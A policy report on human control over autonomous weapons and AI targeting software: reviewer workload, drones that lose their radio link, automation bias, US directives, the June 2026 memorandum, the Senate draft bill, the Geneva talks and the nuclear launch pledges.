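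Nobody can review targets for 12 hours without a break, so an army would need more reviewers than this. If they spend eight hours of each shift reviewing, the 14 become 21 and the 42 become 63. A US Army corps used software to do the targeting work of 2,000 people with 20. An army could therefore staff half an hour's review of every target with 63 people, about 3% of the posts that the software saved.

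Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 15 people working full 12-hour shifts. If reviewers also rejected two candidates for every one they approved, the load would be back to about 1,000 a day. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgment. That may be true, but CSIS gives no error rates, and it surely depends on how many people review the targets.

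A slight shortage of reviewers soon becomes serious. Fourteen people who spend 10 minutes on each recommendation can review 1,008 a day. If the software produces 1,100 a day, the backlog grows by 92 a day and passes 600 within a week.

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, write that people approving strikes are likely to bundle many recommendations into one approval, accept the software's advice without following the checking procedure, or change its settings so that fewer cases reach them. The army can still say that a human approves every strike. Hill and Gerras conclude that human approval throughout an attack will not work in high-intensity war, because each delay makes later decisions more out of date.

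Their account of the short cuts is plausible, but it rests on reported cases and psychology rather than an experiment. The conclusion also assumes that nobody can slow the flow of targets. An army under missile attack can't, but one choosing which buildings to bomb usually can, by asking the software for fewer.

### The link dilemma

A radio link lets a drone's operator stop an attack, but the enemy can exploit it. They can jam the signal, or use direction-finding equipment to trace the operator's transmissions and direct artillery fire at the source. If they break the link's security, they could also hijack the drone by sending it false orders. A drone that needs no link avoids these weaknesses, but nobody can call it off.

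Delay can prevent an operator from stopping an attack even while the link still works. If the picture takes four seconds to reach the operator, the operator reacts in two, and the order takes four seconds to return, a drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres between taking the picture and receiving the order. If the drone was closer to the target than that when it took a picture showing a child there, the order to stop will arrive too late.

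No single factory setting for what drones do after losing their link suits every place, because the risk of hitting the wrong target varies. Suppose jamming cuts the link on 60 of 100 flights, and every drone finds something to attack. With an operator, 1% of attacks hit the wrong vehicle, and without one, 6% do. If the jammed drones fly home, the army makes 40 attacks, of which an average of 0.4 are wrong. If they attack without an operator, it makes 100 attacks, of which four are wrong. Carrying on therefore adds about 56 correct strikes and 3.6 wrong ones. Near villages, where the drone alone might be wrong 40% of the time, it would add 36 correct strikes and 24 wrong ones.

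In a 2012 directive, the Department of Defense took a middle course for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If the link degraded or failed, the weapon could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The invented drone could then finish its dive on an approved tank but could not look for another. The directive's next edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits this rule. It requires more generally that a weapon complete its attacks within the time and area its users intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. A drone still within its permitted hour and rectangle would meet that particular requirement even if nobody were watching it.

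The enemy can also learn what the army's drones do by default when jammed. If they always fly home, one jammer protects every tank within its range. If they always attack, the enemy can jam them over a village and film the damage.

### Evidence the reviewer cannot check

A person can have a working link and enough time and still add nothing to the decision. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog, the researcher Merel Ekelhof describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot drops satellite-guided bombs on a military compound at night, through cloud. The pilot never sees the target, which intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already vetted. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot's approval therefore protects people only if someone checked the target properly beforehand.

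Software may put more people in the pilot's position. Rozouvan writes in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's platform can connect a sensor to a weapon once a human operator has approved the target. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval on a phone or tablet. A device that size can show a picture and a label, but it is unlikely to convey the week of intelligence behind them.

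More time to look does not solve this by itself. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, recounts a 2010 attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. The crew of a Predator drone watched a small group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Trained video analysts at another site told the crew that children were present, but the troops on the ground who made the decision never learned of it. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

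Agreement between sources can mislead too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in a long firefight in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gunners all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions but thinks that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. However, if every sensor had shown only movement on the ridge, the software might have found no contradiction to flag.

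### Boredom and fading skill

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of supervision and that it is largely unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

Psychologists began studying the problem when radar operators in the Second World War became worse at their task during long watches. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* reports that the decline in the classic experiment was most marked after 30 minutes of a two-hour task, and that later researchers found a decline after as little as five minutes. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% fall in detection over half an hour of monotonous work. Weapons crews have stronger reasons to pay attention than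 laboratory volunteers, so these figures may not apply exactly to them.

*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports that people also miss rare targets more often than frequent ones. Making the drone's model more accurate can therefore make its operator worse at catching the mistakes that remain. Suppose the model makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 labels and the operator catches eight. Engineers improve the model until it makes only one mistake in 1,000, which is so rare that the operator catches only 30% of them. Fewer mistakes get through than before, so the improvement is worth having. But if the enemy then finds a disguise that pushes the model back to 10 mistakes, and the operator still catches 30%, seven will get through instead of two.

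Operators' skills also fade from lack of practice. An operator who once identified 50 vehicles a day by eye, and now mostly confirms labels, still has to take over when the software fails. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* notes that people in this passive role can have trouble understanding what has gone wrong and choosing what to do. New officers may never learn to do the job by hand, and a staff of 20 can't do the work of 2,000 if the software goes down.

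It is unclear how quickly targeting skills fade. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that would have the Pentagon study the question. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* recommends retraining people in the skills they are losing and slowing the retirement of older standalone equipment. Both would be expensive. Older equipment, for example, needs spare parts and crews who know it.

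### Pressure to go faster

Commanders have good reason to want speed. Admiral Cooper said in March 2026 that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", as Klare reports. But an officer who spends half an hour on a target while colleagues spend five minutes may start to be seen as too slow.

Pressure to loosen control can come from senior leaders. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon to revise its autonomous-weapons directive to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. Certain weapons remain semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, as Just Security notes. A single order could lift those limits when fighting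 is going badly, whereas a limit built into the weapon would take longer to remove.

Rivalry adds to the pressure to loosen control. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a European policy paper, argues that limits adopted by one side put it at a disadvantage unless verifiable international commitments accompany them. This is persuasive for limits that an enemy can exploit, such as requiring a drone to fly home when jammed. It is less persuasive for an extra hour spent checking a target that can't move, such as a building, because the delay puts the attacker at little disadvantage.

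CNA offers some evidence that a military can take more care to protect civilians with little loss of effectiveness. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan put more work into planning, which included learning what normal civilian activity looked like in an area before an operation. The force caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. But it changed several things at once, so the planning may not explain the whole drop. A war against insurgents is also a poor guide to one against an enemy with its own missiles and jammers.

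### Measures and their costs

Each of these measures eases some of the obstacles, and none is free.

| Measure | What it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on target type, area, duration and number of strikes | Short deadlines, lost links | Real targets outside the limits escape |
| Safe default when the link fails | Lost links | The enemy can stop attacks by jamming |
| Power to abort | Mistakes noticed after approval | Needs a link and a delay before impact |
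| Separate evidence for the reviewer | Evidence nobody can check | Extra sensors, flights and time |
| Judgment recorded before the AI's advice appears | Uncritical approval | Extra minutes for each target |
| Staffing limits | Too many recommendations, pressure for speed | More staff or fewer strikes |
| Training with known errors | Boredom, fading skill | Time away from real work |
| Logs | Hidden short cuts | Storage and secrecy; they help only afterwards |

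Limits on area and time let people make decisions while they still have time to think, and the effects of the two limits multiply. If a drone that searches 20 square kilometres for an hour meets four civilian vehicles on average, halving both the area and the time should cut that to one, provided traffic is steady. The drone would also find fewer tanks, unless the commander already had a good idea where they were. The time limit is probably more reliable, because an enemy who disrupts satellite navigation can make the drone leave its area but can't stop its internal clock.

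Being able to abort is of little use if the only control is an all-or-nothing switch. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence what the system was doing. The drone could instead circle for 30 seconds after choosing a vehicle and send back a picture before it dives. A stop order contains far less data than video, so it may get through jamming that blocks the picture. The operator would then need another way to learn that something was wrong. The order would also need protection against forgery.

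The reviewer needs evidence that is independent of the first source, which for the drone might mean sending another aircraft. Writing down the reviewer's own judgment first, mainly to keep a record of it, might add two minutes per target. At 1,000 targets a day, that would require three more people.

Staffing limits work only if the software enforces them. If each target must get at least 10 minutes of review, one reviewer can handle at most 72 in a 12-hour shift, so the program should not show that person a 73rd. Otherwise, the backlog will push reviewers towards the short cuts that Hill and Gerras describe.

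Planting errors in the review queue reduces boredom because reviewers see errors more often. Suppose supervisors add 10 false targets a day to the queue of 1,000, and reviewers catch six. Reviewers are then perhaps also missing 40% of real errors of the same kind, and finding this out takes 100 minutes of review. But the software must cancel a planted target as soon as someone approves it, and a fault in that step could kill people. A training copy of the system that is not connected to any weapon is safer, although reviewers may be more alert when they know it is an exercise.

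After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, according to Hawley, but it did not make the training much longer. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares how the Army handles Patriot with how the Navy handles Aegis, and finds that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways. A better console therefore won't make up for poor training.

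Logs are a simple way to check whether people follow the other rules, though they can't stop a strike. A useful log would record what the reviewer saw, how long they looked and whether anyone had changed the settings. The Senate draft that Liang describes would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository for failures and near misses. Officers who expect investigators to use the records against them may write down as little as possible, so the army would have to protect those who report their own mistakes.

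The table does not include adding another person to approve each target. Kahn warns that putting a human in front of a machine does not automatically reduce risk, and can increase the load on people already under stress. A second approver also doubles the hours of review, for little benefit if both people see the same screen.

### When speed protects civilians

Most of these measures slow an attack, and delay can also kill civilians. A rocket launcher that drives away while officers check the target may fire on a town an hour later. People also make many of the mistakes that human control is supposed to prevent. CNA found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, in which troops attack civilians they believe to be fighters. In Kunar in 2011, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw people on a nearby ridge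 who seemed to be digging, one of whom seemed to be carrying a weapon. The people were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the soldiers' attack killed one and wounded four.

An unmanned aircraft can wait for a better look because it has no crew who could die if the enemy fires first. Software can also search far more material for signs of civilians than people could. CSIS cites a 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day's images from one company's satellites. Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI designed to weigh the risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person advised by software, but they have not tested this.

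The argument for speed is sound if tests show that the system attacks the wrong people less often than soldiers do in the same conditions, and if the army uses some of the time saved for checking. This is most likely where there are few civilians. CNA suggests starting with air defence and underwater weapons, while Ramos accepts that autonomy may work at high altitude and on the open ocean but not in close ground combat. Even in the air, the Patriot cases show that friendly crews may be at risk.

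Even with a lower error rate, an army will hit more wrong targets if the number of strikes rises faster than the rate falls. At a 4% error rate, 100 strikes hit four wrong targets. If software halves the error rate but lets the army make 500 strikes, the army hits ten.

Better equipment has also failed to reduce civilian harm in the past. CNA reports that during one period in Afghanistan, drone strikes caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft, despite the drones' good cameras and precise weapons. It blames a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing and too much faith in the drone itself. The later gains in Afghanistan came largely from work done before anyone had to decide whether to shoot. Software could help with this work too, for instance by learning when farmers normally use a road before the commander draws the drone's search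 area across it.

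## What do laws and military policies require?

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of war governs attacks with any weapon. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian property. They must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and choosing a weapon and time that will spare civilians.

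These duties fall on people. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the Pentagon's law-of-war manual also states that the rules bind persons rather than weapons. If the hypothetical drone destroys a harvester, its commander, not the drone, may have broken the law. The duties also depend on what a person expected and could feasibly have done. A recognition model doesn't assess a tank's military value or how many people live in the house beside it, so a person has to weigh that value against the risk to those people, before launch if they can't do so later.

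Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This duty is hard to apply to the drone because a commander whose link is down cannot learn either fact. On a lenient reading, the commander has broken no rule, since the law does not require the impossible. On a stricter reading, the commander made cancelling impossible by setting the drone to attack alone when it could have been set to fly home. The stricter reading fits the rule's purpose better, but artillery shells cannot be recalled either, and firing them is not unlawful for that reason alone. The time between the decision and the impact must therefore matter, though the protocol sets no limit on it.

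More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia and China. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, though its basic duties also bind them as customary law. Armed forces mostly investigate themselves. The protocol provides for an international fact-finding commission, but the commission needs the consent of the states involved to investigate, and Russia withdrew its standing consent in 2019.

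### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select their own targets. It excludes mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and munitions that an operator steers by hand. The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

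The directive's central phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment", but neither the 2023 edition nor the previous one defines what level is appropriate, according to the Arms Control Association. American diplomats said at UN talks in 2018 that the word "appropriate" was deliberately flexible. Allies have made similar choices. British policy, for example, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. This flexibility is reasonable in a policy that covers both missile shields and search drones, but a commander can't tell from the phrase whether an hour is too long for a drone to search over farmland.

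Other parts of the directive are easier to apply. Commanders must use a weapon in a way that fits its design, testing, operator training and approval. If the drone's approval rests on summer tests, for instance, a commander who sends it over snow could violate the directive, and the drone could fail. Trained operators must also be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off.

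Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The invented drone would need both reviews because the requirement covers weapons that have an autonomous mode as well as a semi-autonomous one. If its makers removed the setting for attacks without a link, it would need neither review, but commanders could not then restore the setting in the field without the same approval.

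The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review, though not from testing or legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction on targets
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

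The exemption for defending bases probably covers Patriot batteries in automatic mode, a use of autonomy known to have killed friendly crews. A Patriot in that mode shot down an American F-18 in 2003.

Retraining a weapon can mean it needs another review. The officials must review it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Because this rule mentions algorithms, it suits the drone better than the Army's rule on new legal opinions, which depends on intended use and effects. Someone must still decide whether this month's model differs "substantially" from last month's.

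The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review for urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense. A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or waivers had covered those that did. Congress now has a way to find out about later waivers, because the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers waiver notifications.

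The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each attack. A defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This is misleading because the directive has a procedure for approving weapons that attack without any further human decision. The directive also does not stop the United States from selling such weapons abroad, which Human Rights Watch criticises because the government would lose exclusive control over them.

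Targeting software is a harder case because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and a program that recommends buildings to bomb doesn't obviously count as one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That definition would fit the case of Iran, where software helped choose thousands of targets for weapons that may have contained no AI. But it would be hard to limit. Ordinary databases also shape target lists, as the outdated record behind the school strike at Minab shows, and three senior officials cannot review every database.

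### The June 2026 order

President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. No updated version was public by early December, so the 2023 text was still the published policy. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which may contain further rules.

The White House memorandum pushes for speed, but it also directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. The drone meets this definition while its radio works, but not when jamming cuts the link. The memorandum does not settle whether the drone must then fly home or whether it is enough to have designed it with a link, so officials could interpret the requirement either way.

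The policy, which came a few months after the dispute with Anthropic, is more detailed on suppliers' control over the software. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year.

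The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the order only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Senator Ruben Gallego, who had already questioned the plan to revise the directive, told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the directive's 2023 edition as a Pentagon official, is less concerned about a revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thinks Congress should write the human role into law. A president can replace a directive with a memorandum, but cannot change a statute unless Congress passes another one.

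### The Senate's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would do roughly what Horowitz suggests. It would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by law and keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force with commanders and operators. As Liang describes it, weapons would have to allow human supervision, let people intervene or end an attack, give controllers enough data to monitor them, and have fail-safes that allow manual control. The bill would also make the directive's review process law.

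In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write that the measure would effectively override the president's order by preventing the Pentagon from removing people from the kill chain. This is probably an overstatement, because the bill would make permanent a directive that already permits autonomous weapons, and Liang notes that the committee largely endorsed such weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

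The bill's requirement for a way to intervene could be stricter than anything in the directive. If it applies throughout an attack, it would rule out the drone's setting for attacking without a radio link, along with weapons like Israel's Harpy that nobody can stop after launch. If it applies only to the design, a radio that usually works might be enough. The bill is stricter about planning, because according to NOTUS it would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. That could cover the headquarters assistant, though the bill doesn't define appropriate judgment.

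The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in June on an 18–9 vote. Senator Mark Kelly, who had added a provision on human responsibility, voted against the bill because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the Iran war. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it later that month. The committee's text will not be binding unless both chambers agree on it and the president signs it.

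### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The experts' working draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", though "context-appropriate" is no more exact than the Pentagon's "appropriate". Versions from 2025 connect the phrase to limits on types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. The careful commander in the earlier example had set some of these limits.

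UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting such negotiations. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, the seven wanted a binding treaty within a year and more than 100 states favoured a new law. An all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. On the morning of 21 November, the parties agreed instead to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

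Some news outlets reported that the talks had collapsed and others that states had agreed to start developing rules, and both descriptions are fair. The new mandate calls for a text, which goes further than more discussion, but it does not use the word "negotiate", and Russia can object again in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

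Russia maintains that existing law is sufficient, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States also opposes binding rules and, according to The Science Diplomat, proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

Since 2018, China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines the unacceptable ones very narrowly. A weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, acts without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped, attacks indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The invented drone would be acceptable under that definition because it stops at 3 p.m. and learns nothing in flight. Every other weapon described so far would probably be acceptable too.

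The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has long promoted the law of war, has urged states since 2021 to adopt much stricter rules. These would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and would limit the rest to attacking military objects in places without civilians. Humans would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene. The drone would break two of these rules, because it searches farmland, where civilians may be present, and keeps searching for targets when nobody can contact it.

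### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 20 November, the day before the Geneva decision, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding between the presidents of the United States and China, who had met in Shenzhen. He gave two versions of it, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and neither side should launch a major operation without a person involved.

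The difference matters for ordinary weapons. A jammed drone that attacks one tank would violate the first version but not the second, because attacking one tank is not a major operation. Even the first version requires only that a person be "involved", and the officer who switched the drone on might count.

China said AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. But Voice of America found no mention of the agreement on military decisions in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement may still be useful politically, because each side can quote it if the other fields something alarming. The two governments had announced a channel for AI incidents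 in September, which gives them a way to raise complaints.

### Nuclear launch decisions

The promises about nuclear weapons are clearer because they concern a single decision. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision. Russia has made no comparable public pledge.

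The American rules have changed since then. A 2024 government framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to a president's nuclear decision. Trump's memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum underlying that framework, together with "associated guidance", which seems to include the prohibition. The rescission did not transfer any launch decision to AI. Congress had already stated, in the defence act for 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires deliberate human action. The Senate's draft would go beyond this statement of policy and prohibit outright the use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

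The Senate text leaves out the broader ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed. It also doesn't cover early warning. If warning software shows that 200 missiles will land in 12 minutes, the president makes the decision, but bases it almost entirely on the software's output. A rule about who decides would not have prevented the false alarm of 1979, which came from data on a training tape.

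### Who could check?

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What a commander must do | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | All states and their forces | Distinguish, weigh expected harm, take precautions | Mostly the military itself; sometimes courts |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US Defense Department | Use the weapon only as tested and approved | Pentagon offices; Congress's auditors |
| June 2026 memorandum | US national security agencies | Keep AI use within the law and answer for it | The White House and the agencies |
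| Senate draft | Nobody until it becomes law | Supervise the weapon and be able to stop it | Pentagon testers; Congress |
| Geneva mandate | States, only to work on a text | Nothing yet | Nobody |
| Trump–Xi understanding | Nobody legally | Keep a person involved, at least in major operations | Nobody |
| Nuclear pledges | The governments that made them, politically | Leave the launch decision to a person | Perhaps foreign intelligence services |

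Even the domestic checks are weak. The Senate bill would have the Pentagon's operational test office ensure that these weapons work against realistic enemies, but Liang notes that the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, but Oliverio reports that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished in April 2026. The council responsible for coordinating that work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

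It is harder to check whether another country complies. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether two drones that look identical would behave differently after losing their communications link. Even if an inspector could read the software, the army could replace it the next day.

Inspecting records afterward is more promising. If an army broke an agreed limit on 5% of its drone flights, inspectors who read 60 complete flight logs, chosen at random, would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). They would also need a reliable count of flights, or the army could withhold the logs that showed violations. Few armies would show their logs to an enemy in wartime, though they might seal them for a neutral body to open later.

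### Would a binding treaty help?

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law is too vague. It requires commanders to take feasible precautions but doesn't specify how long a drone may search for and attack targets without supervision, or whether those targets may include people. Armies could answer these questions differently and all believe they were acting legally. A treaty could set common limits before the weapons become too widespread to restrict.

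A treaty could have some effect without perfect verification. In 1995 the parties to the same Geneva convention banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined that ban, although it has no inspectors. But blinding lasers offered only a modest military advantage, and armies had other ways to achieve the same result, whereas self-guiding drones address a problem that Ukrainian and Russian soldiers face every day.

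Opponents object that a treaty would restrain mainly the states that were already careful. For example, the United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which its supporters negotiated outside the consensus system. The ban made the mines much less acceptable, but in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. Countries with the most dangerous neighbours might treat a ban on autonomous weapons the same way.

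A treaty would also be hard to draft. A broad definition of the banned weapons could include missile defences that save lives, while a narrow one like China's might not cover any weapon that anyone wants to build. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that new technology can make an AI policy outdated within six months. A treaty is much harder to amend than a policy. A nonbinding agreement is easier to revise and more likely to include the United States, but a government can ignore it without breaking the law.

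States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid Russia's veto by using the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus to start negotiations. In December 2024, 166 states voted for an Assembly resolution on these weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join the treaty. It could still affect them through allies that did, because a state that had banned drones from hunting people might refuse to host or buy such drones.

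The case for binding rules is strongest where a limit barely reduces a weapon's military usefulness and leaves evidence of compliance. For example, a treaty could require every autonomous weapon to carry a timer that stops it from attacking after a set period. An enemy could exploit a timer less easily than a rule that the drone must fly home when jammed, and investigators who recovered an intact drone could check it for a timer. Harpy and the hypothetical drone could both comply, so the rule would be far weaker than what the Red Cross wants. But governments that reject a ban would have less reason to refuse a timer requirement.
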